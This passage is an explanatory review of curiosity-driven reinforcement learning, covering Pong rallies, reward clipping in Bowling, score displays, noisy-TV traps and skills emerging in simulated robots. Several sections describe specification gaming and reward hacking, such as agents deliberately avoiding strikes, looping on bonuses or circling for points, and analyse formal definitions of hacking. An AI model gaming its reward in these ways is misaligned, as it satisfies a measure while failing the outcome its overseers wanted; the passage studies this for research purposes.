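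Part of the game-design explanation can be tested without new training, because Matusch and colleagues released their recordings. One could generate thousands of scoring rules for Seaquest, each giving a point for visits to one screen picked at random from all those that any agent reached. One could then count how often the curiosity-only agent outscores the random agent. If it won with about 70% of these rules, winning in 70% of real games would be no evidence that the designers' choices had helped it. The recordings cover only three Atari games, so this would give a rough estimate of how often a curiosity-only agent wins when the scoring is arbitrary.

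## Long rallies and flashing scoreboards

Keeping a rally going in Pong takes much the same skill as winning, since both require returning the ball. The two aims conflict only when a player is good enough to place its shots. A player trying to score then sends the ball where the opponent can't reach it, which Burda and colleagues' curious agents seem to have avoided doing.

### Pong against the built-in opponent

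In Atari's Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down and wins a point when the other side misses the ball. The game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the recorded score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. The curious agent's games kept getting longer after this score leveled off. Burda and colleagues concluded that the agent was maximizing the number of bounces, and OpenAI reports that the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win, even against the game's built-in opponent.

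If rallies get longer while the score stays flat, the opponent must be missing less often, not just the agent. Suppose each misses 4% of the balls that come to it, so they win about equally many points. If only the agent improved, to 2%, it would win two-thirds of the points and its score would rise. The opponent is a fixed program that never learns, so if it misses less often, the agent must be sending it easier balls. The exception is an agent that loses nearly every point, because it could take longer to lose each one without changing the score.

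The opponent's program makes this plausible. According to Atari Archive, a website on the history of the console's games, Joe Decuir wrote it for the 1977 cartridge so that a person could practice alone. The computer's paddle follows the height of the ball but skips its adjustment every eighth frame, so it gradually drifts out of line. It lines up again whenever the ball bounces off a wall. People beat it by hitting the ball at a sharp angle with the edge of their paddle, or by getting the ball moving too fast for the computer's paddle to follow. To prolong rallies, an agent would probably return the ball gently from the middle of its paddle.

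An invented example shows why a curious agent might play this way. Suppose each step of a rally earns a curiosity reward of 0.5, because the path of the ball is hard to predict. After each point come 50 steps that earn only 0.05, while the game serves again and play goes through a familiar opening. With rallies of 100 steps, the average reward per step is

(100 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.05) / 150 = 0.35.

With rallies of 1,000 steps, it is

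(1,000 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.05) / 1,050 ≈ 0.48.

The 50 dull steps follow every point, so the agent loses about 22.5 in reward, before discounting, whether it wins or loses the point. It therefore has no reason to prefer winning. It should learn to return the ball but also to avoid shots that its opponent will miss. Ending the rally would increase its total reward only if the end brought a surprise worth more than 22.5.

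The example assumes that rallies stay harder to predict than serves. If the forward model learned the ball's movements so well that a rally step also earned 0.05, the agent would earn the same reward however long a rally lasted. In the real experiment the games kept getting longer, so rallies probably stayed at least somewhat harder to predict than what followed them.

### One network on both paddles

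To test how much their agents' behavior in Atari games depended on playing against a hard-coded opponent, Burda and colleagues used a policy trained on curiosity to control both paddles in Pong. The two players shared the first layers of the policy network, which then split into a branch for each paddle. If each paddle can move up, move down or stay still, there are nine joint actions. Neither side is rewarded for beating the other, so the setup is closer to one person playing with both hands than to a match.

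Rallies could grow even longer here, since training could reduce the misses on both sides. They eventually became so long that, after a certain number of steps, the game began cycling randomly through background colors and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The policy then collapsed, and the graph of game length shows a jump at that point.

Burda and colleagues don't explain the collapse in detail, but their training method suggests a reason. Once the agent's actions stop affecting the game, no action is better than any other, and any differences in estimated advantage are noise. Because the method rescales the advantages in each batch, that noise can change the policy as much as a real difference would. The changing colors also remain visible as changes in brightness after the conversion to grayscale, so the network receives screens unlike those it trained on. The randomness of the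 colors could also keep the prediction error high, though the agent can't have been seeking that effect before it first encountered it.

The researchers say that the rallies broke their emulator, the program that imitates an Atari console, but the cartridge may have been working as designed. When scotchegg (2021) asked a collectors' forum about odd colors in *atari 6 switch colour issues or is it ok*, another member replied that several early games cycle through colors to protect the screen, including when a finished game sits idle. *Combat Disassembly* (Dodgson and Bensema, 1997) annotates the code of another early cartridge, which disables the joysticks when no game is in play. If Pong has a similar timer, a very long rally could have set it off. This is a guess, as neither source covers the 2018 experiment.

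### Bowling

OpenAI reports that the curious agent learned to play Bowling better than agents trained directly on the score. This is less surprising given how those agents received the score.

Some Atari games award single points and others award thousands, so researchers often clip each reward to between −1 and 1 in order to use the same training settings for all of them. The agent then cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) names Bowling as one of three games in which clipping is known to be harmful.

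Clipping does harm here because of when the game awards points. A game has ten rounds with two throws each. *FRESH* (2020), a paper on training agents with human feedback, explains that when a player knocks down all the pins in a round, the game adds the points for it to the reward at the end of the next round. Suppose a player bowls a strike, clearing all ten pins with the first throw, and then knocks down seven pins in the next round. The strike is worth 10 + 7 and the second round 7, so the player gets 24 points in a single reward, which clipping reduces to 1. A player who knocks down seven pins in both rounds gets only 14 points, but in two rewards, each clipped to 1. After clipping, the worse player therefore scores higher, 2 to 1.

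Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares (a spare clears the pins with two throws). They note that a perfect run of strikes brings one reward of 300 points, which counts as 1 after clipping, so the agent's best strategy is to knock the pins down one by one. The agents that the curious agent beat were trained on the clipped score, so they had a reason to bowl badly. Beating them is weaker evidence for curiosity than it sounds, and a fairer comparison would use an agent trained on the unclipped score.

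OpenAI's researchers think the curious agent learned to bowl well because the scoreboard flashes after a strike and the flashing is hard to predict. The points would then be incidental. A strike also sends all the pins flying at once, which could be hard to predict too, so a curious agent might seek strikes even without the flashing.

One could distinguish between these explanations by changing the scoreboard. If the agent stopped bowling strikes when nothing flashed, the flashing would be the likely cause. One could also make the scoreboard flash only when the ball misses every pin. If OpenAI is right, an agent trained on that version should learn to miss the pins.

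### How a displayed score leaks the task

Removing the end-of-episode signal eliminated one source of information about the task, but the Atari agents could still see the score. A curiosity reward is supposed to be independent of the task, but the forward model has to predict features of the whole screen, which in many games includes a running score.

Such a display can attract a curious agent in several ways. The digits change when the agent scores, and the forward model may fail to predict the change. Some games, such as Bowling, also show a visual effect. A high score can also be a new image. If an agent has never got past 4,000 points, the forward model has never trained on a display of 4,310, and the agent can keep finding new numbers as long as it keeps beating its record.

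Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, show how readily a network uses this information. They trained networks to predict from an Atari screen whether the player had just scored, then blurred one region of the screen at a time to see which affected the prediction most. In Seaquest, the score display had the most effect. The network could detect a point from the changed digits without learning anything about submarines or sharks. In Breakout, the ball had the most effect, apparently because the display there updates one step after the reward, too late to help. Removing the score from the screen made the predictions in Seaquest much noisier but didn't change those in Breakout. They recommend removing the display whenever researchers test whether a network can learn a game's reward.

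Their networks were trained to predict points, but a forward model isn't, so the same pixels may affect a curious agent less. The digits cover a small part of the screen, and random features may barely encode them. Song and colleagues' test with a hidden score showed that the display isn't the main reason curious agents score points, but it could matter a great deal in a single game such as Bowling.

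In Pong, this leak gives a curious agent no reason to prefer winning, because a digit changes whichever side wins the point. If the change were surprising enough, the agent would have a reason to end rallies, by missing the ball if that were easier. The long rallies suggest that the change was not that surprising. In most Atari games, though, the score only goes up, so a change on the display nearly always means that the agent has done something the game rewards.

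Researchers can now run such tests fairly easily. *JAXtari* (2026) provides modifiable versions of Atari games, including a Pong whose score stays at zero. Training one curious agent on that version and another on ordinary Pong would show whether the changing digits affect how long rallies last.

### When curiosity is a proxy

Burda and colleagues never gave their Pong agent the aim of winning, so a rally of 1,000 steps is as much a success by its own reward as a 21–0 victory is for an agent trained on points. Someone who wanted an agent that wins could use curiosity as a proxy, though a poor one in Pong, but Burda and colleagues were not using it that way, so the agent had no proxy to exploit.

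The researchers use the word "proxy" the other way around, describing the game score as "just a proxy for pure exploration," since a game's rewards could be arbitrary and might not match how the agent explores. By that standard, the score failed in Pong, because it stopped reflecting the agent's continued improvement at what it was trained to do.

This matters for the term "specification gaming." *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." One of its examples is the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The intended outcome was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

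The circling boat and the endless rally look alike, but only the boat was supposed to be doing something else. The boat also earns the same reward for a green block on every lap, whereas a curious agent driving the same circle would soon learn to predict it, and its reward would shrink. A rally rewards a curious agent only while it keeps producing situations that the forward model gets wrong.

The agents that avoided strikes in Bowling are a much better example of specification gaming. Their designers wanted a high score, rewarded a clipped version of it, and got agents that did well on the clipped version by bowling badly. Training on the real task reward doesn't prevent this if a convenient change to that reward alters which behavior earns the most. Toromanoff and colleagues found other agents trained on clipped scores that settled into loops. In Bank Heist, for instance, bonuses reappear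 when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same one repeatedly until time ran out.

Krakovna and colleagues also include agents that exploit bugs in a simulator, such as a robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. The two-paddle Pong agent doesn't belong with these, even if the color cycling was a bug, because it gained nothing from the failure before reaching it, and the failure then destroyed its policy.

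### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a definition that makes no mention of anyone's intentions. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the returns that a policy π can expect under two different reward functions. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

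In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other.

The introductory example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. If the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, its reward is unhackable with respect to the owner's. It sometimes gives equal scores to outcomes that the owner ranks differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. If the robot gets a reward for the attic alone, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer.

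Curiosity and score are hackable in the invented Pong example because they rank two policies in opposite orders. A policy that wins every point in 100-step rallies has an average curiosity reward of 0.35 and scores 21, while one that splits the points in 1,000-step rallies averages 0.48 and scores about 0. The clipped and unclipped scores in Bowling are also hackable, since only one of them ranks the player with the strike higher.

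Curiosity reward and distance are almost certainly a hackable pair in Super Mario Bros., even though new scenery and distance nearly always come together. Suppose that, by both measures, the best policy runs through level after level and the worst stands still at the start. A third policy spends part of its time in secret rooms. On a scale from the worst policy to the best, it gets 60% in curiosity reward but only 40% in distance. A fourth policy tosses a coin before each game to choose between the best policy and the worst, so it averages 50% on both scales. It beats the secret-room policy on distance but loses to it on curiosity, and that disagreement between the two measures makes the pair hackable.

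The same trick works whenever at least one policy falls at different points on two rewards' scales. Skalse and colleagues use it for policies that can remember the coin toss, and prove a similar result for policies that choose each action from the current situation alone. If all such policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. If only a limited number of policies are allowed, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist, as with the cleaning robot.

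The theorem assumes a fixed reward function, so it applies at most to a snapshot of a curiosity reward, which changes during training. Skalse and colleagues also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking," and they call their own definition arguably too strict. Curiosity is hackable with respect to the score in both Mario and Pong, so the definition can't explain why the Mario agent crossed levels while the Pong agent stopped trying to score. That difference depends on which policies training finds.

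The definition is also symmetric, so it gives the same answer whichever of the two rewards is called the proxy. This is useful here because Burda and colleagues treat the score as a proxy for exploration, while others might do the reverse. Anyone using the definition still has to specify which reward they care about.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. According to the restatement in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy.

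Whether the long rallies count as hacking then depends heavily on the base policy. A random player in Pong loses almost every point. If the forward model predicts lost points poorly, the curiosity reward will be highest just when the score falls, so it may not qualify as a proxy for the score. Even if it did, an agent could hardly do worse than the random player, so the long rallies wouldn't count as hacking. They would if the base policy were a competent player, provided that curiosity correlated with winning in that player's games.

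Mario passes this test easily with a random player as the base, because scrolling brings new scenery and the curious agent got much further than random play would. In Bowling, a clipped score clearly correlates with the actual score in ordinary play, but the policy that maximizes the clipped score would do worse than a base policy that bowls for strikes with some success. This test matches the ordinary meaning of reward hacking better than Skalse and colleagues' test does. The 2018 agents' poor scores in Atlantis don't show hacking in this sense, because the definition concerns the best possible policy for the proxy, which those agents may not have found.

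### A difference of aims or a warning about scores

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways to view specification gaming, and both also fit these results. Exploiting a loophole is a good sign when the purpose is to test a learning algorithm, because the agent has found a way to get the reward it was given, but it is a problem when somebody needs the intended outcome.

From the first perspective, the rallies are harmless. Nobody trained the agent to win, and it became skilled at something else. The rallies are also useful evidence that curiosity shaped its behavior, because the agent's score didn't keep improving, as it should have if the agent had learned to aim for winning.

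The results also suggest that an agent's score can mislead people about what it has learned, and Bowling and Mario illustrate this better than Pong. Someone who saw only the curious agent's Bowling scores would reasonably conclude that it had learned to bowl for points. If OpenAI's explanation is right, it had learned to make a scoreboard flash, and it would keep scoring well only as long as the game flashed for strikes. In Pong, the score stops rising, which reveals that the agent isn't playing to win. But someone who looked only at early training, when the agent was learning to return the ball, could have concluded that curiosity teaches an agent to win. Skalse and colleagues warn more generally that simple behaviors that do well on the true reward can appear early and lead people to trust a proxy that later pulls the agent away from what they wanted.

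Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict reward in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal block. An agent that stands on the block hides it from view. The network learned to give a reward of about 1 whenever no goal was visible, wherever the agent was. Policies trained on this mistaken reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even after the researchers added a second goal. But if the grid contained an object that made the goals disappear, an agent following the mistaken reward would go to that object and never reach a goal.

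Nobody tried to teach the curiosity-trained agents to win, so the rallies are a weak example of failed training, and the results don't show how often a serious attempt would fail. They do show that a good score in Mario or Bowling is compatible with having a different aim, because we know that the agents never received the score. With an agent trained on a more sensible proxy, the same score would be harder to interpret, since the agent could be aiming for the score or for something else.

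A better test of what an agent has learned is a situation where playing for points and playing for long rallies call for different actions. One of the modified Pong games in *JAXtari* has a "lazy" opponent, which returns the ball and then stays still until the player hits it back. An agent that plays for points should aim as far from the opponent's paddle as it can, while one that plays for long rallies should hit the ball straight to the paddle.

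## When prediction error stops measuring novelty

Researchers want a curious agent to go where it can learn something, and they reward prediction error as a proxy for this because errors are usually large in new situations. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that forward-model curiosity and RND both assume that large errors mark situations worth exploring. When that assumption fails, an agent can keep earning a high reward without finding anything new.

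### Where prediction errors come from

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

- The model has trained on few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model cannot fit the outcome, because it lacks necessary information or is too simple.
- Training fails to find the best predictions the model could make.

Prediction error tracks novelty only when it comes from a shortage of examples. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it. Error can also come from randomness, which causes aleatoric uncertainty that more data doesn't reduce. Even in a game with no randomness, error can persist because the model lacks information. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the screen shows how many keys the player is holding but not which doors the player has already opened, so a model given only the screen will sometimes predict the wrong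 outcome. The curiosity reward combines all of these errors into one number.

Suppose one feature of the next screen is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the model trains. Suppose the error in a new corridor is 1 in the first round of training and halves each round after that, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The corridor gives more reward in the first two rounds, the two give the same reward in the third, and the random feature gives more from the fourth round on.

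A real random event usually changes many features at once. Four independent features of this kind would give a total reward of 1 at every step, as much as the corridor gives on the first visit, and would do so indefinitely. Even the single feature can keep an agent from exploring. With γ at 0.99, collecting 0.25 per step forever gives a discounted return of 25. If the nearest unexplored area is 100 steps away and the agent receives no reward on the way, that area must offer a return of more than 68 for leaving to be better than staying.

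The reward also depends on how different the random outcomes look. For a model that predicts as well as possible, the average squared error equals the variance of the outcome. A coin toss that decides which of two screens appears therefore gives the agent a large reward if the screens are very different and almost none if they are nearly identical.

### A television in a maze

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment, and Burda and colleagues built a version of it for their 2018 study. One of the study's 3D mazes, made with the Unity game engine, had nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

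The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when trained long enough.

Inverse-dynamics features tend to leave out things the agent cannot affect, but they may not protect against this television, because the agent controls the channel. A network that has to infer the agent's last action from two successive views can learn that a sudden change of picture means the agent changed the channel, so its features will probably include the picture. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish between noise present whatever the agent does and noise the agent triggers. Inverse-dynamics features can filter out the first kind but may fail on the second.

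This experiment shows that a source of randomness can badly delay an agent that has a task. All the agents had a goal reward, which doesn't fade with repetition and gave them a reason to leave the television. A curiosity-only agent would have no such reason and would probably stay longer, but Burda and colleagues don't report testing one.

### Why ordinary games seemed safe

Burda and colleagues built the television maze because they hadn't seen this problem in their games. That is probably because an Atari game is a fixed program, in which the same actions from the same internal state always lead to the same result. The researchers don't mention sticky actions in describing their Atari setup, and *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) describes Montezuma's Revenge without sticky actions as largely deterministic. In such a game, most events that surprise the agent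 become predictable with training. The random colors that ended the long Pong rallies were an exception, but the agent found them by accident.

Some Atari games contain events that a player cannot predict from the screen. In Bank Heist, the player drives through a maze, robbing banks and dropping dynamite on police cars. According to Jarrett and colleagues, nobody can predict where new banks will appear or where the dynamite will explode, so an agent that seeks prediction errors would endlessly enter and leave mazes while dropping dynamite. When they tested a prediction-error agent, it soon stopped making progress, even without sticky actions. Similar unnoticed traps could have lowered a few scores in the 2018 study.

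### Back and forth between two rooms

Sticky actions add randomness to every game. In the RND paper, the game repeated the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. Burda and colleagues used this setting to compare RND with a forward model that predicted random features of the next observation, keeping the rest of the method the same. Both agents also received the game score.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. When the agent stands near the edge of a room, one more step may or may not take it across, depending on whether the game repeats an earlier action. The forward model can't predict which of two completely different screens will come next, so its error stays high.

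If a step crosses the edge 75% of the time, even the best prediction has an average error of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, times the squared distance between the features of the two screens. Elsewhere in the room, a repeated action usually moves the player's character only a few pixels, which changes the features much less. That is probably why the agent settled at the edge. An RND agent earns little reward for staying there once both rooms are familiar, because its network makes small errors on whichever one appears.

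The researchers saw similar behavior in Pitfall! and Private Eye. The table gives mean scores at the end of training for three of the six games they tested.

| Game | RND and score | Forward model and score | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent with forward-model curiosity did worse than an agent with no curiosity, so the randomness outweighed any benefit from exploring. In Venture, however, the forward-model agent did almost as well as the RND agent with the same sticky actions. Randomness is a serious problem for a forward model only if the agent can find a place where a small chance event has large visible consequences.

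The clearest evidence from agents trained on curiosity alone comes from Jarrett and colleagues, who trained two methods on Montezuma's Revenge without the game's score, using three random seeds for each. BYOL-Explore is a prediction-error method that learns its own features during training, and BYOL-Hindsight is their modification of it, meant to ignore noise. Without sticky actions, the two methods explored about equally well. With sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress from the start, while BYOL-Hindsight still found most of the rooms.

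Sticky actions also make the game harder to play, but this explains a lower score much better than it explains why BYOL-Explore hardly explored. BYOL-Hindsight faced the same difficulty, and its score fell by about 75% while the number of rooms it found fell by only about 25%. Jarrett and colleagues think it still reached distant rooms at some point in training but died more often and spent most of its time in the early ones.

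### Separating noise from novelty

Jarrett and colleagues explain their method with a bet on a die. An agent bets on six and loses. It couldn't have predicted the loss, but once it knows that the die showed another number, the loss follows from the rules. An agent that can explain every loss this way has nothing more to learn from the game, even though it still can't predict the rolls.

BYOL-Hindsight trains an extra network to summarize, after each outcome, what was unpredictable about it. The agent's model then reconstructs the outcome from this summary, the situation and the action, and the reward comes mainly from the remaining error. Without a further restriction, the summary could be a copy of the outcome, and the error would vanish even in places the agent had never seen. The method therefore also measures how much information the summary contains about the preceding situation and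 action, and trains the network to minimize it.

The researchers tested the method in a small maze, again without any task reward. In one version, doing nothing covered the agent's view with random pixels. The BYOL-Explore agent did nothing over and over, while BYOL-Hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. RND also did much worse in this version, even though the correct output for each image is fixed. Each pattern of random pixels is a new image, and the network being trained may never learn to match the random network's output on all of them. An RND agent should stop getting much reward from a television with 20 fixed pictures, since it can learn all 20, but static could keep rewarding it for a very long time. In another version, blocks that moved at random stopped BYOL-Explore about halfway through the maze but caused RND no trouble.

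Hou and colleagues still describe exploration in the presence of noise as an open problem. Their method uses Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement in a model's predictions. It trains a second network to estimate how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of that earlier error minus the logarithm of the current one. In the example above, the random feature has an error of 0.25 before and after the update, so its reward is zero. The corridor's reward is log 2, or about 0.69, in every round in which its error halves.

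In their experiments, which included a 3D maze and several Atari games, the method explored more of the maze than the alternatives did and earned higher game scores when its reward was combined with the score reward. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the ideal version of the method's reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

Belikov doubts that a better reward will be enough. An agent that seeks control over its surroundings can get stuck on a switch with many settings, much as a prediction-error agent gets stuck on noise, and he thinks the problem affects all rewards based on information. He suggests changing the environment so that every action uses energy. When an agent ran low, its controls would become noisy or some of its actions would be disabled, and it would have to leave the switch to recharge.

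Noisy controls could attract an agent that seeks prediction error, although they would discourage one that seeks control. Sticky actions, a form of noisy control, kept the forward-model agent at the edge of a room. Disabling actions would be a safer way to get a curious agent to move on.

### The alarm machine

A noisy television mostly wastes an agent's time, but pursuing intrinsic reward can also make an agent permanently lose information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a simple machine on which this happens.

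The machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the agent gets no report, but the display stays on and shows a random color and a digit that depends on the button each time the agent presses one. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It knows from the start exactly how the display works, so it can learn nothing by pressing the buttons.

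Viteri and colleagues compare histories to define precisely which choice is more informative. A history is the complete record of what an agent did and observed. One policy's history can reproduce another's if some procedure can turn it into a made-up record with the same statistics as a real record from the other policy. The procedure can use the history and random numbers, but no separate information about whether or when the alarm will ring. Given enough time to collect data, it must work to any desired accuracy for every possible alarm.

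A procedure can use the history of an agent that inspects to reproduce the history of one that plays. It copies the alarm observations, works out the digits from the buttons the playing agent would press, and picks the colors at random. The reverse is impossible. Suppose an agent has played for 1,000 steps and heard nothing. Its history is the same whether the alarm will ring at step 1,001 or never, but the inspection report would be different. The procedure can do no better than toss a coin and be wrong half the time. Playing for longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always be set for a later step. If an agent inspects with probability s, the smallest possible error is (1 − s)/2, or 0.1 for an agent that inspects 80% of the time.

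Viteri and colleagues then work out which policies earn the most under various intrinsic rewards. Three common kinds of reward favor skipping the inspection:

- A count-based reward pays more for observations that the agent has seen less often. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros and earns at most about 16 over 64 steps. With the display on, it can earn about 23 by pressing the same button every time, because its observations are more varied. From 64 steps on, every policy that maximizes the total reward skips the inspection.
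- A surprise reward pays the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent assigned to an observation. The inspection report and the first thing the display shows in play mode are equally surprising, at 2 bits each on average. After that, the random color adds 1 bit every second step in play mode, while the blank display adds nothing.
- An empowerment reward pays for how much the agent's choice of buttons could affect a later observation. An active display is worth 1 bit every second step, and a blank one is worth nothing.

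The surprise result applies most directly to the 2018 agents, since their reward is a special case of surprisal. The agent in this example already predicts as well as possible, so a better forward model would not help. The count-based result is less expected, because counts are often a good defense against noise. The reward for each observation shrinks with repetition, but here the reward for a long run of zeros shrinks even faster.

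Four other rewards, all based on how the agent's beliefs change, do favor inspection when later rewards count for less. Viteri and colleagues compared these four rewards in a second example with four hidden bits. One choice reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals three one at a time but never the fourth.

| What the reward measures | Alarm machine | Four hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained about the world | Inspects | Learns all four |
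| Squared change in beliefs | Inspects | Learns all four |
| Absolute change in beliefs | Inspects | Learns only three |
| Squared change in the square roots of beliefs | Inspects | Learns only three |

The absolute change fails because it rewards several small steps more than one large one. Before learning anything, the agent gives each of the 16 possible combinations a probability of 1/16. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability to 1 and lowers the other 15 to zero, for a total change of 1.875. Learning a single bit doubles half of the remaining probabilities and sets the other half to zero, for a total change of 1, so learning three bits separately gives a total reward of 3. Information gain gives a reward of 4 bits for learning all four and only 3 for learning three.

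The two rewards that pass both tests can still fail to favor the more informative policy, depending on how the agent adds them up. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the total runs forever, every policy on the alarm machine gains the same 2 bits. An agent that only listens will eventually hear any alarm that rings, and as the silence continues, it becomes almost certain that none will, so it has no reason to prefer the report. This tie arises because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent considers all of them possible, the undiscounted totals for information gain and squared change always favor a strictly more informative policy. They also construct a score that does so for any set of worlds, but no general method can compute it.

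Belikov's claim that all information-based rewards share the problem is therefore too strong for an ideal agent. It may be right in practice, because these results assume the agent knows every possible world and updates its beliefs perfectly, which a neural network learning from a game's screen cannot do.

These results all concern policies that maximize a reward exactly, and Viteri and colleagues do not claim that trained agents behave the same way. An agent in training tries many actions, so it may see the inspection report early on even if its final policy skips it. A network that had to learn how the display works would also make some errors that reflect real novelty. And in most games, unlike with the alarm machine, a player who makes the wrong choice can usually choose again in the next game.

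The curious agent got further in Mario, where little is random, when it was better trained. But on the alarm machine, an agent that seeks surprise would skip the inspection more reliably as it learned better.

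## How behaviors appear, fade and can be reused

A curiosity-only agent seldom keeps using a skill for its own sake, because the reward for using it fades, as the reward for collecting keys did in Montezuma's Revenge. Learning a new behavior can also erase the old skill, because the policy network uses the same weights for both. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

Groth and colleagues followed this process for much longer than most studies. They argue that researchers miss useful skills by treating curiosity only as a bonus for a particular task or as a quick way to explore, because by the end of training an agent has lost much of what it learned earlier.

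### A robot arm and a humanoid

Two simulated robots, the OP3 humanoid and a JACO arm, each trained for 100,000 episodes with prediction error as their only reward. The arm has six joints and a gripper with three more, and it worked in a bin with a red cube and a blue cube. Each of its episodes lasted 400 steps, or 20 seconds. Neither robot used a camera. The arm's policy received 72 numbers, including the positions and speeds of its joints and of the cubes, and the forward model predicted the next set of numbers directly.

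The 2018 agents learned with PPO, which discards each batch of play after learning from it, whereas this system kept a large store of past play. It calculated the curiosity reward for each stretch of play only once, when the forward model trained on that stretch. The policy therefore learned from rewards based on many recent versions of the forward model, which should smooth out the drift in the reward but can't stop it.

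The researchers describe the following sequence. The episode numbers are approximate.

| Episode | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pushes both cubes around, then up the bin's sloping walls, where they are easier to pick up | Learns to balance, then stumbles forward and backward, barely lifting its feet |
| 15,000 | Starts to prefer the red cube and lifts it for sustained periods | Still stumbling |
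| 25,000 | Picks up a cube reliably without using the slopes | Still stumbling |
| 30,000 | Still lifting | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Takes cubes out of the workspace and carries them a long way, but lower down | Balances on one foot, catches itself when falling backward, and learns to sit down |
| 55,000 | Still carrying | Walks again, now with quick turns and backward leaps |
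| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Balances again, adding knee bends and stretches |
| 80,000 | Starts to move both cubes at once | Still varying earlier movements |

Groth and colleagues suggest that the arm kept lifting the cube because the forward model made new prediction errors when the cube was in the air. That would also explain why the arm stopped: once the model could predict a cube in the air, holding one up earned no more curiosity reward than leaving it on the floor. The arm kept some of what it had learned, though, because it still had to grip a cube to carry it and probably to stand it on a corner. Skills seem to last as long as the agent needs them to reach something unfamiliar.

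The humanoid's return to walking and balancing is harder to explain. Its new arm movements may have made walking unpredictable again, or the forward model may have become worse at predicting movements that the humanoid had stopped making. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

These timelines are rough evidence. Both robots were simulated, each timeline comes from a single run, and the researchers identified most of the behaviors by watching the robots. They measured how well the arm reached for and lifted the cubes and how well the humanoid walked, but they did not measure sitting down or standing a cube on its edge. They report that varied, recognizable behaviors emerged consistently, but another run could produce them in a different order or leave some out.

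### Saved policies as helpers

The simplest way to keep a skill is to save a copy of the policy before training changes it. Groth and colleagues saved one every 100 episodes, or about 1,000 copies per run. They then trained a new policy, starting from random weights, to make the arm lift the red cube. A hierarchical learning method combined this policy with five saved copies, which were picked at random from one part of the curiosity run and kept fixed. The arm could therefore push and grip cubes from the start, whereas an untrained arm would almost never lift a cube by accident and so would have no reward to learn from.

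The researchers compared helpers from three periods: the first 10,000 episodes, episodes 10,000 to 20,000, and episodes 20,000 to 30,000. They also trained the arm with a hand-designed curriculum that gave it extra rewards for reaching and moving the red cube. They ran each condition with five random seeds. Helpers from the two later periods sped up learning about as much as the curriculum did. The researchers report no such speedup from the earliest helpers, which is consistent with the arm having hardly begun to lift anything by then.

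This is good evidence that a skill learned from curiosity can be useful after the agent has moved on from it. It is weaker evidence that curiosity can replace a curriculum in general. The researchers tested one task, which the arm had already taught itself. They didn't test helpers from after episode 30,000, when the arm was turning from lifting to carrying. The helpers also required up to 30,000 episodes of curiosity training, while the curriculum required only two more reward functions. This extra training would be easier to justify if the same saved policies helped with many tasks.

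Someone would also have to decide which copies of the policy to keep. Groth and colleagues call this an open question, since a reward function written in advance can only detect behaviors that somebody thought of. They also suggest, but did not test, saving old versions of the forward model. A model saved before the arm learned to lift would keep making large errors about cubes in the air, so a new policy rewarded for those errors would keep being rewarded for lifting them.

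### From one Mario level to the next

A skill that no longer earns reward in one environment can become useful again in another. Burda and colleagues trained Mario agents on level 1-1, then continued training them on level 1-2 or 1-3. For comparison, they trained other agents on the new level from scratch. Curiosity was the only reward throughout.

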